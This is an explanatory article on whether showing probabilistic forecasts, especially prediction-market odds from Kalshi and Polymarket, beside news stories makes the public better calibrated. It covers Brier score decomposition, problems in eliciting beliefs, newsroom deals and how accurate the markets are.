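# Does Showing Probabilistic Forecasts Beside the News Make the Public Better Calibrated?

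## What does it mean for the public to be well calibrated?

A probabilistic forecast gives a future event a numerical chance, such as 70%. News organisations increasingly print these forecasts beside their stories. Some come from statistical models, panels of human forecasters or AI systems. Others come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and traders and journalists read the price as a probability. For example, CNN agreed in December 2025 to use data from the prediction market Kalshi, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025).

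A story about a close Senate race might print "68%" beside one candidate's name. The 68% is the candidate's chance of winning, not a share of the vote. A reader who knows nothing else about the race and has good reason to trust the source should be about as confident that the candidate will win as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of 68 red balls and 32 white ones. A defeat should surprise this reader only a little. Someone who has spent a month knocking on doors in the state may reasonably end up at a different number.

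### Why one event cannot test a forecast

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a candidate is given a 68% chance of winning, either a win or a loss is compatible with that forecast.

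On the day of the American midterm elections in November 2026, Kalshi's traders gave the Democrats a 73% chance of taking the Senate, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*. The Democrats took it, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), but forecasters who had said 55% or 99% could have claimed the same success. In August, traders had given Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%", which is correct, but any forecaster could say the same after a miss unless the forecast had been 100%.

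A miss like that is some evidence against the forecast. A 95% favourite is ten times as likely to lose if the race was really a coin toss as it is if the 95% was right. But people notice the misses after the fact. If a market correctly priced a hundred races at 95%, about five favourites would still lose, and those five would get the headlines.

So a test needs many events. Suppose a source gives a 68% probability to events that happen 58% of the time. The observed frequency varies by chance, and that variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so it takes roughly a hundred events for a ten-point error to reach two standard errors. A weather service that issues daily forecasts soon collects that many. Presidential elections happen only every four years, which is why Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential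 Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that society lacks the data to judge such forecasts empirically.

Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, according to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of whether people can learn calibration by watching a machine. So we cannot tell who is calibrated from a poll that asks each person about one election.

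### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual yardstick for a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 68% scores (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10 if the candidate wins and 0.68² = 0.46 if the candidate loses. Answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some papers add up the gaps for both outcomes, "wins" and "loses", and so get figures twice as large. *Calibration in Context* (2026) is one of them.)

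The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score works out to

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term. The second is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster who wants a low score does best by reporting their honest belief. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Over many forecasts the score splits into three parts, a result that Murphy published in 1973 and that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) restates:

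Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the forecasts by the probability stated. Say the forecaster gave the probability f_k on n_k occasions out of N, and that a share o_k of those events happened. Write ō for the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen in general. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \; + \; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

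Calibration error is the squared distance between the forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happened. The literature often calls it "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. Resolution is the extent to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen at different rates. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

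Suppose two newspaper readers forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Reader A gives every event a 30% chance. Reader B gives 30 of the events a 90% chance, and 21 of those happen. B gives the other 70 a 10% chance, and 9 of those happen.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Reader B | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.154 |
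| Reader B, after correction | 0 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.141 |

Reader A is perfectly calibrated but has told people only the base rate. Reader B's calibration error comes almost entirely from the 90% forecasts, since only 70% of those events happened: 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.012. The 10% forecasts, where the frequency was about 13%, add less than 0.001. Giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's knowledge warrants is called over-extremity. Yet B can sort events into likely and unlikely ones, and that ability outweighs the over-extremity by more than five to one.

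In the table's last row, B learns to say 70% instead of 90%, and 13% instead of 10%. This removes the calibration error and leaves the resolution unchanged. Relabelling can't help A, who has nothing to relabel. The same limit appears in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. Market prices scored 0.141 in one comparison, and a statistical correction changed this only to 0.139, an improvement too small to distinguish from zero. The prices' main weakness was that they separated successes from failures poorly, which adjusting them cannot fix.

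Poor calibration can lead to bad decisions. Suppose each reader can place a bet that wins 1 when an event happens and loses 4 when it does not, so that betting pays only above 80%. Reader B bets on all thirty of the "90%" events. Twenty-one happen and nine don't, so B wins 21, loses 36 and finishes 15 down. Reader A never bets and breaks even. At even stakes, B would have finished 12 up. The harm from miscalibration depends on the decision, and readers may use a probability from the news for decisions the publisher never had in mind.

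Giving probabilities that are too extreme can even cancel the whole benefit of knowing something. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the images showed blasts, and at the start the novices classified about 70% of all the images correctly. But their calibration error was about 0.065 and their resolution between 0.047 and 0.059, which with an uncertainty of 0.25 implies Brier scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.27. Answering 50% for every image would have scored 0.25. Almost half of the novices' answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, which was too extreme for their accuracy.

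### A calibrated group of miscalibrated people

The public can look well calibrated on average even when no individual reader is. Suppose 70% of a set of events happen, and half of the readers give each event a 90% chance while the other half give it 50%. The average answer is 70%, so a pollster who published only averages would report a perfectly calibrated public, even though half of the readers guessed too high and half too low.

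Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) found a similar pattern in the laboratory. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* analysed the estimates of eleven people who watched coloured rings come out of a virtual box and repeatedly estimated the chance that the next one would be green. The mix in the box changed from time to time without warning. Each person made 10,000 estimates and earned money for accuracy. The median of the pooled estimates tracked the true probability across the whole range, but some individuals leaned towards 50% and others towards the extremes, and these leanings persisted with experience. The sample is very small, but with 10,000 estimates per person, the individual leanings are unlikely to be noise.

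Surveys usually do the opposite, asking many people a few questions each, and their results can be misleading about individuals. *Do opinion leaders know more?* covers 2,022 people who judged nine statements about agriculture and rated their confidence. It measures calibration as each person's average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. By that measure, 51.7% were overconfident, 28.7% were underconfident and only 0.9% were exactly calibrated, with nearly a fifth inside a band of five percentage points either way. Much of this apparent miscalibration could be luck, because a perfectly calibrated person whose confidence averages 67% must get exactly six of the nine statements right to land inside the band, and will do so only about 27% of the time.

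Overconfident people outnumber underconfident ones by too much for luck to explain, but the choice of questions might explain part of the gap. Researchers tend to pick tricky questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number skills and probability judgment, notes in its review of earlier work that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers instead sample questions at random from a natural setting.

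### Four things that "improves public calibration" could mean

Suppose, then, that an editor claims that printing the 68% improves public calibration. The claim could mean any of these:

1. Understanding: readers grasp that 68% means a defeat in about one case out of three, and that it is a chance of winning and not a share of the vote.
2. Adoption: readers move towards the number. Someone who thought the race a toss-up goes from 50% to 60% or 68%.
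3. Accuracy: readers' beliefs about the event in question get closer to its real chance, so that over many such events their Brier scores fall.
4. Transfer: readers' unaided judgments improve on other questions, where nobody has printed a number for them.

These can easily differ. Suppose the candidate's chance really is 68% and three readers start at 50%. By the formula above, a reader who stays at 50% has an expected penalty of (0.50 − 0.68)² = 0.032, and a reader who adopts the forecast has none. The third reader sees 68%, decides the outcome is settled and goes to 95%. That reader's penalty is 0.073, more than twice the penalty for ignoring the forecast. The forecast moved the third reader's belief in the right direction but made it less accurate, because the reader misunderstood what 68% meant.

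If instead the source is wrong and the real chance is 45%, a reader who fully understands the number and adopts it goes from a penalty of 0.0025 to one of 0.053. A sceptic who understood it equally well but didn't change their estimate would be more accurate. Adopting a source's forecasts therefore makes people more accurate only to the extent that the source is reliable.

Transfer is the most demanding of the four. If a newspaper printed good forecasts on hundreds of questions and its readers copied them all, they would match the source's calibration and resolution on those questions for as long as the forecasts kept appearing, even if they learned nothing. To detect learning, a researcher has to take the forecasts away and test people again. In the blood-cell study, participants made 100 judgments before they saw the machine's predictions and 120 afterwards without them. Calibration is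 notoriously hard to teach, even in training designed to teach it.

### How researchers find out what people believe

Measuring the public's calibration requires getting probabilities from people. The common method is to ask for the "percent chance" of an event on a scale from 0 to 100. For quantities such as an investment's value, researchers ask a series of questions. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes one such series from the Survey of Economic Expectations, an American household survey. Interviewers asked people to imagine $1,000 in a mutual fund and to name the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth in a year. They then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four thresholds. Someone who had named $600 and $1,100 would get the thresholds $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100. The answers show how likely the person thinks outcomes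 across the whole range are. Researchers can also check the answers for consistency, because the chance of exceeding a threshold cannot rise as the threshold does.

The best-known fault in such data is an excess of answers at exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed it in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, where 50% is not a sensible estimate. They traced it to open-ended questions, and it disappeared when they gave people an explicit response scale. The cause seems to be the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use in ordinary speech to mean they don't know. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, argue that people also answer 50% in surveys when they mean this.

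Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) found support for this reading by asking people directly. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, 1,020 people estimated their chances of living or dying within ten years, then said whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know. People explained a 50 as "don't know" more often than they did other answers, and those with little education or weak number skills were especially likely to do so. The "don't know" answers also tracked age and illness less closely, as one would expect if they reflected little real belief.

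Gouret looked for contradictions between answers to estimate how many were uninformative, without asking respondents what they meant. For example, a respondent who says that the fund will be worth at least $600 contradicts himself if he then gives a 50% chance that it will be worth more than $500. Using checks of this kind, Gouret estimated that at least 65% of the 50s in three waves of the survey were uninformative. Throwing out every 50 would not fix the data, because 50s made up at most 70% of the answers he could identify as uninformative. Most of the rest were other round numbers.

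People who answer 50 because they have no idea distort tests of a printed forecast's effect in several ways. If the true chance of an event is 5% and a fifth of respondents answer 50 for this reason, the average answer is 14% even when everybody else is exactly right. In a race that really is a toss-up, the same uninformed answer counts as perfectly accurate. And a person who answers 50 before seeing a forecast of 68% and 68 afterward appears to have changed a belief by 18 points, but may have had no belief before seeing it.

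Economists have tried to get better answers by paying for them. A popular scheme, the binarized scoring rule, offers a fixed prize and uses the Brier score to set the chance of winning it, so people have the best chance when they report what they believe. But reporting a number near that belief lowers the chance only slightly. Someone who thinks an event is 68% likely has a 78% chance of winning if they say so and a 75% chance if they say 50%. With a $4 prize, the size of the bonus in the blood-cell study, the difference is worth 13 cents.

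In practice the scheme can backfire. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that telling people how the incentives worked made their reports less truthful and pulled them systematically towards the centre of the scale. In their working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), full information about the incentives produced error rates above 40%, and only 15% of participants reported the truth consistently. It seems that people misperceived the incentives, and they told the truth most often when the experimenters did not show them the payoff figures. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the centre bias in their *Replication Report*. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared such schemes with plain unpaid questions and found that the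 theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. A pull towards 50% would make over-extreme people look better calibrated than they are, and would make readers who had fully adopted a 68% forecast look as if they had moved only part of the way towards it.

An experiment that asks two groups the same question, and shows the forecast to only one, avoids some of this bias, since a bias common to both groups largely cancels in the comparison. Answers of 50 that mean "I don't know" need separate treatment. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people, asked those who answered 50 to its stock-market question whether they thought a rise and a fall equally likely or were unsure, and analysts then left out the unsure. Leaving them out of a study of forecasts in the news would be a serious loss, because people with no idea of the chances stand to gain most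 from seeing a forecast.

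## Who puts probabilities beside the news, and what do they expect from it?

American newspapers printed election odds decades before modern opinion polls existed. In November 1905 the *Washington Post* described ordinary voters following the betting market "with feverish interest", since they had no other way to find out which way opinion was moving. The political scientist Andrew Hall quotes the passage in Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*. He also describes the presidential race of 1916, when the New York betting market favoured Charles Evans Hughes over Woodrow Wilson, the eventual winner. Democrats complained that the market was rigged, and newspapers reported the complaint along with the odds.

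Polling took over from the 1930s, and prediction markets later returned through universities. In *Gaming the System*, Ross (2026) describes how three economists in Iowa City came up with the idea for a market in 1988, after Jesse Jackson won Michigan's Democratic caucuses by a landslide that the polls had missed. In 1999 the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* published daily prices from a market on the city's state election, where each party's price represented its expected vote share. The local headquarters of the Free Democrats emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts, explaining that many citizens mistook the prices for poll results (quoted in Hall).

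Election models reached a mass audience in 2008, when Nate Silver started the website FiveThirtyEight. These models start from the polls and simulate the election thousands of times with random polling errors. A candidate's win probability is the share of simulations they win. By 2016 several newsrooms ran their own models, and the best-known ones all made Hillary Clinton the favourite.

### The deals of 2025 and 2026

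The latest probabilities to appear beside the news come from two companies that run prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. When Kalshi announced its CNN deal in December 2025, it promised a live ticker during segments that use its data, with the network's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, leading the coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *Odds and Ends* (2026) describes Enten going through polling numbers while a green ticker underneath gave a 36% chance that the United States would take control of any part of Greenland before January 2029, and a 51% chance that Ariana Grande would have a number-one song this year.

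Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told Axios that CNN does not pay for the data. Whether Kalshi pays CNN is less clear. Vincent writes in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims* that it does, but Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the companies had mostly not disclosed who pays whom, or how much.

CNBC followed on 4 December 2025. Kalshi (2025) described a multi-year exclusive deal that would put its prices and a ticker on programmes such as *Squawk Box* and *Fast Money*, and create a page on Kalshi's site for markets that CNBC selects. CNBC's standard disclosure calls this "a commercial relationship that includes customer acquisition and a minority investment". The journalists Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, explain that this means CNBC earns money when a viewer becomes a Kalshi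 customer and gains if Kalshi's value rises.

Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced a partnership on 7 January. Polymarket's prices now appear in data panels on the websites of the *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's*, *MarketWatch* and *Investor's Business Daily*, and in some print pages. Dow Jones also promised an earnings calendar showing what traders expect companies to report. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *Dow Jones signs deal with Polymarket to add prediction data across outlets* (2026).

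Under a March 2026 deal, the Associated Press supplies vote counts and race calls to Kalshi, as it does to broadcasters and technology companies. Critics often list the agency among the news organizations that show odds beside their stories, but the announcement does not mention any plan to do so.

Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media and FOX One* (7 April 2026) calls its deal with Kalshi a "sponsored integration". TheWrap's *Fox Corp, Kalshi Strike Deal to Bring Prediction Data to TV, Streaming* points out that this means paid product placement. Kalshi's prices go to Fox News, Fox Business, Fox Weather and the streaming service Fox One, but Fox News keeps them out of its election coverage because it has its own election data team. A Kalshi spokesperson said that Fox would not air markets on war, terrorism, death or assassination, according to the Washington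 Examiner's *Fox partners with Kalshi to integrate betting forecasts in content*.

On 30 September, CBS said that its midterm coverage would include data from Kalshi, "our prediction market sponsor". Zhang (2026), in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their "Prediction Market Sponsor," Into Election Coverage*, describes segments in which Anthony Salvanto, who runs the network's polling, showed its polls on control of Congress next to Kalshi's odds.

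At Fox and CBS, the company that supplies the probabilities pays the newsroom, whereas a newsroom that commissions a poll pays the pollster. The probabilities may still be good, but their presence on screen is no evidence that an editor thought they were the best available.

### The case for the practice

The core argument for market forecasts is that traders lose money when they are wrong. Kalshi made this argument when it launched a page of midterm forecasts in July 2026, saying that its prices come from people willing to risk money on an outcome, while polls record what voters say they prefer (Reuters, *Kalshi debuts US midterms hub for election forecasts and polling data*, 2026). On CNN, Enten repeatedly reminds viewers that traders "put their money where their mouth is".

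Pundits, by contrast, rarely face consequences for their mistakes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave this complaint academic backing. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 experts and scored them. On average the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue, and the more famous ones tended to be more overconfident. He later ran tournaments that scored volunteers' forecasts and co-founded Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, so he too has a commercial interest in the idea.

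But Tetlock's findings support scoring forecasts against outcomes, which is different from displaying a market price. A broadcaster could publish a running Brier score for every source it quotes, including its own commentators. No one committed to doing this in the announcements of the CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and Fox deals. In the CNN announcement, Kalshi supported its claim to accuracy with a single example, that it had called New York's mayoral election eight minutes after the polls closed.

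Supporters also point out that readers can check a forecast given as a number, but not one described as "a real possibility". This advantage is lost if journalists misdescribe the number or leave it out. On 7 January 2026 Enten and his co-host discussed a 43% price on President Trump acquiring part of Greenland. One called it "a pretty high chance" and the other "a very high chance", though the price implied that he probably wouldn't. In June, CNBC ran a headline announcing that traders "say" Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt "will advance" to a runoff for mayor of Los Angeles. The headline gave no probability, and Pratt didn't advance.

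Mansour makes a more ambitious claim, that markets can "depolarize the conversation". In Columbia Journalism Review's *Kalshi's Tarek Mansour Wants to 'Depolarize the Conversation'* (2026), he says Kalshi aims to show the polls, the votes, the odds and the fundraising, and "let people make their own independent judgments". This is plausible if partisans accept the odds, since two people who both accept 60% have less to argue about. But within two weeks of the CNN deal, Abe Hamadeh, a Republican congressman, complained to the federal regulator about a network with a "long-documented record of partisan manipulation", according to his office's press release, *Congressman Hamadeh Demands Answers from Commodity Futures Trading Commission Regarding CNN/Kalshi Partnership* (2025). Democrats made a similar complaint in 1916 about a number they disliked.

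The market companies have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to want their odds in the news. American states are suing to have prediction markets treated as gambling, while the companies want to remain financial exchanges under a single federal regulator. Sports make up about 80% of Kalshi's trading and politics 4%, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Rupar and Legum. In April, Columbia Journalism Review suggested that the companies need visible markets on politics and economics to avoid looking like bookmakers, and that news organisations help supply subjects for those markets and make the companies look respectable.

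Hall's defence is more qualified. He thinks market prices are a useful supplement to polls, which he says are getting worse because few people respond and pollsters struggle to tell AI-written answers from human ones. But he wants broadcasters to report only markets with enough money in them. When he looked at Kalshi in December 2025, moving JD Vance's price for the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little over $30,000. The market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race was so thin that a small sum would have moved the price a long way, and he would not report it with any confidence. He also recommends that television show an average price over time instead of the last trade. Hall discloses that he earns consulting income from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi.

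At least one academic who championed prediction markets has had second thoughts. In Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on what the president would say. Wolfers worries that when some traders have inside knowledge, others may stop trading, but he thinks regulation could fix this.

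### The case against it

Jonathan Reiss, a co-founder of the campaign group Media and Democracy Project, objects to putting prediction market odds in the news, even while accepting for the sake of argument that markets forecast better than anything else. In *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*, Reiss (2026) calls the practice "casino journalism" and argues that odds crowd out what is at stake. The press critic Jay Rosen had long made the same complaint about election coverage, using the phrase "not the odds, but the stakes". Reiss's example is a *Wall Street Journal* item of 30 March 2026, which reported that Polymarket's traders saw a chance of over 70% that American forces would enter Iran within a month. Reiss says it gave the odds and a link to Polymarket, but no reporting that would help a reader understand the odds.

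Rupar and Legum counted 58 CNBC articles between December 2025 and early July 2026 that did little more than advertise a Kalshi market. CNBC has had a reporter dedicated to producing them since April. Rupar and Legum also counted at least 115 CNN segments built on Kalshi's odds, more than one every two days. These counts show that the practice is routine, but not that it crowds out other coverage, because nobody has shown what the reporter or the airtime would otherwise have been used for, and the CNBC articles average only about two a week.

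Vincent, who directs the journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, makes a different objection. He thinks journalists mislead people when they call a market price a "chance" and show it like a poll result. A poll samples the relevant population and counts each person about equally, whereas a price gives more weight to people who stake more. Suppose one trader has $10,000 and thinks an event 80% likely, while ten traders with $1,000 each think it 50% likely. If they all stake in proportion to their wealth and confidence, the price settles near the wealth-weighted average, 65%. The plain average of the eleven opinions is 53%.

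Vincent is right that 60% in a poll and 60% in a market are different quantities, and the Berlin email suggests that politicians noticed the confusion 25 years ago. The market price may still be a good forecast, because weighting by money helps if the people with the most at stake know the most. The New Republic's *The Media's Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil's Bargain* cites research from London Business School and Yale that attributes the markets' success to informed traders, who make up fewer than 4% of accounts. Critics' complaint that traders do not represent the public is therefore a good reason not to read the price as public opinion, but a much weaker reason not to read it as a forecast.

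The ticker also leaves out information that readers of polls have come to expect. Pollsters normally publish a sample size, interview dates and a margin of error, while a line on CNN's ticker shows only an event and a price. Kalshi's site lists the amounts on offer at each price for those who know where to look, but a viewer can't tell from the ticker whether $300 or $30,000 would have moved the number. Unlike a forecasting model, a market price has no author who can explain why it changed overnight.

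CNBC and CNN have not always told their audiences about their ties to Kalshi. Rupar and Legum found at least 22 CNBC pieces that mentioned Kalshi without the standard disclosure, and they list eleven between 10 June and 2 July. They don't say how many pieces carried the disclosure, so the failure rate is unknown. On 26 June a *Squawk Box* host told Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, that Kalshi gave him a 9.5% chance. Viewers saw a graphic of the odds and a code they could scan to reach Kalshi, but the hosts did not mention that CNBC part-owns the company. In the segment that Columbia Journalism Review watched, CNN credited Kalshi for the figures but did not tell viewers about the partnership. A CNN spokesperson said the data are one source among several and have "no impact on editorial judgment".

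That code on the screen raises the last objection, that showing the odds draws people into gambling. Cable news viewers are disproportionately old, and people over 65 are a growing share of American gamblers. Lia Nower, who directs the Center for Gambling Studies at Rutgers University, told the magazine that the industry has already won over young people through sports betting and now wants middle-aged and older people to bet online. CNN gave no sign of tracking how its odds affect older viewers. Kalshi says that about 70% of visitors to its site only check the odds, but that leaves about 30% who trade, a high rate for something that CNN and Fox present as information.

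### Newsrooms that say no

In 2026 the *New York Times* considered a deal between Kalshi and The Athletic, its sports publication. The union objected mainly that readers might doubt the independence of the paper's reporting on prediction markets, and that New York's attorney general had called Kalshi an illegal gambling operation (NewsGuild, *New York Times and The Athletic workers demand company scrap Kalshi deal*). The staff added that a partnership would endorse Kalshi's data as a guide to the future when "facts prove otherwise", but gave no such facts. A source told Front Office Sports that The Athletic had already dropped the idea of a prediction-market partnership for other reasons and was still discussing advertising (*New York Times Union Demands Company Abandon Kalshi Talks*, 2026).

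*The Prediction Market Predicament* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that the chief executives of the *Times* and *The Atlantic*, Meredith Kopit Levien and Nicholas Thompson, questioned at a media conference in September 2026 whether embracing prediction markets could undermine trust. Polymarket approached More Perfect Union, a news outlet focused on working-class issues, about putting odds in its stories. The outlet instead made a critical 21-minute video about prediction markets.

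These refusals stem mostly from concerns about independence, reputation and gambling. A newsroom with the same concerns could still print a probability from a statistical model or a panel of forecasters, neither of which requires readers to open a betting account.

### How many people see the odds, and do they trust them?

Verasight's *What Americans think about prediction markets* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 adults. About 69% were at least slightly familiar with prediction markets, but only 9% were very familiar, and 80% never bet on them. Some 45% thought the markets do society more harm than good, 17% thought the reverse, and 38% weren't sure.

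A February poll of 1,008 likely voters gave a more favorable picture (Paradigm, 2026). Paradigm, an investment firm that has put money into Kalshi, paid for the poll and led its write-up with the finding that 36% of voters "already use" prediction markets. Most of those people do not bet. Of all voters, 19% said that they only browse the odds, 11% that they put money down and 6% that they do both, so about a quarter look at odds for information. Yet just 39% said that they had heard, seen or read anything about the markets in the past year, which is hard to reconcile with 36% using them. Only 3% of voters aged 65 or over had ever put money down.

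Even the number of bettors is uncertain. Paradigm's figures imply that 17% of likely voters are bettors, about 20% of adults in Verasight's survey said they bet at least a few times a year, and an NBC News poll in March found that 3% of Americans were investing in prediction markets. Different questions may explain part of the gap, and people who join online survey panels may be unusually interested in betting.

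Neither Verasight nor Paradigm asked whether people had seen a market price in a news story, or whether they believed it. Paradigm's favourability question comes closest, with 32% favourable, 20% unfavourable and 48% without an opinion. However, people can dislike a betting company and still trust its odds.

### Claims that can be tested

Most of the arguments on both sides are about measurable effects on audiences. The executives promise that people will be better informed about the events on the screen, but they don't promise in any of their announcements that people will get better at judging events that have no market price.

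| Claim | Who makes it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices beat polls and pundits | Kalshi, Enten | Score all of them on the same few hundred events |
| Viewers can tell a price from a poll | Salvanto explains the difference on air; Vincent doubts that viewers get it | Show a "60%" and ask what it is 60% of |
| Audiences judge future events more accurately | Mansour | Show the odds to a random half of a sample and compare Brier scores |
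| A shared number cools partisan argument | Mansour | Compare the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' estimates with and without the number |
| Odds crowd out substance | Reiss | Add odds to a story for some readers, then ask everyone about the policies in it |
| Sponsored odds cost an outlet trust | The *Times* union; Kopit Levien and Thompson raise it as a question | Vary whether the number appears and whether a sponsor's name appears with it |
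| Odds on the news recruit gamblers | Reiss, Nower | Compare new accounts among people who do and don't see the odds |

The recruitment claim may be the easiest to check. CNBC's deal includes customer acquisition, so CNBC or Kalshi is presumably already counting the viewers who sign up.

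## How good are the probabilities that readers are shown?

Readers who copy a published forecast also copy its errors. Suppose a source gives a 70% chance to each of a large set of events, and 83% of them happen. A reader who adopts the 70% forecasts has an average calibration penalty of (0.70 − 0.83)² = 0.017. A reader who had no idea and stayed at 50% would have a penalty of 0.109, so copying a flawed source can still be a large improvement.

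### From a price to a probability

A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to collect 70 cents, so buying at 62 cents looks profitable. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances. In *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's trading records, Fan, Sun and Zhao explain that the price would be the implied probability if traders cared only about average profit and tying up money cost them nothing.

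Those conditions hold only roughly. Suppose everyone agrees that an event two years away is 95% likely, traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest. Traders will pay at most 88 cents for the contract (0.95 ÷ 1.04²). Someone betting against the event will pay at most 5 cents, which corresponds to a price of 95 cents. Nobody gains by correcting a price between 88 and 95 cents, so it can stay anywhere in that range. Fees widen the range further.

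Thin trading also makes a market price less reliable as a probability. If the highest bid is 30 cents and the lowest offer is 50 cents, the last trade could have happened at either price, so a ticker that shows the last trade can jump 20 points without any news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) lists this spread, fees, traders' attitudes to risk and their differing beliefs as reasons for caution in reading a price as a probability.

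Researchers have known since the 1940s that bettors tend to pay too much for long shots and too little for favourites. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) mentions several competing explanations, including a taste for risk and a tendency to misjudge probabilities. Le warns against assuming any of them without evidence from the market in question.

Very large traders can also move the probabilities. Much of the evidence for prediction markets comes from exchanges that capped each person's stake, such as PredictIt, where the limit was $3,500 per market. In 2024 Kalshi announced that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million, and a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market containing one rich trader with a biased view. The price shifted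 in proportion to that trader's share of all the money. It drifted back as others bet against it, but more slowly when they were influenced by the price itself. But a rich trader may be right. The French trader had commissioned his own polls, and Trump won.

### What "93% accurate" means

The political scientists Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. "Better than chance" means, roughly, that the price was on the correct side of 50 cents.

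These are hit rates, which don't measure calibration. A source that gives every favourite a 67% chance is perfectly calibrated if 67% of them win, though its hit rate is mediocre. If 93% of favourites win when a source gives each of them only 55%, its probabilities are badly wrong despite its superb hit rate.

Hit rates also depend on the type of question. The least accurate markets were the niche ones, such as bets on a candidate's exact winning margin or on whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and Polymarket listed more of these than the other exchanges. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly, though PredictIt was still more accurate. Busy markets were no more accurate than quiet ones of the same type. This slightly weakens the case for Hall's advice that broadcasters use only markets with plenty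 of money in them, though his advice also rests on the cost of manipulation.

Someone with no knowledge can get a respectable hit rate. Only 31% of the Polymarket political contracts in Le's data paid out, so answering "no" every time would have been right 69% of the time. Polymarket advertised in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before markets closed. Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of its yes-or-no markets end in "no", and that a market on something that never happens counts as correct if its price stays low.

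One way to judge prediction-market prices is to check how often events that happened had been priced at 50 cents or more. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, 25 Polymarket contracts were open on whether a strike would come by a given date. Of the 18 that the strike settled as "yes", only 8 were priced above 50 cents at that point. A day ahead, prices were on the right side of 50 cents for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions.

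That measure doesn't test calibration either, because it counts any event that happens after a 20% forecast as a miss, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The Iran case does show how much a headline depends on the deadline. On the same day, the contract for a strike by 28 February stood at 20 cents and the one for a strike by 31 December at 75. An editor could have written "Traders see a 20% chance of a strike" or "Traders see a 75% chance of a strike", and either would have misled a reader who missed the date. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about an eighth of the information in such prices concerns when an event will happen.

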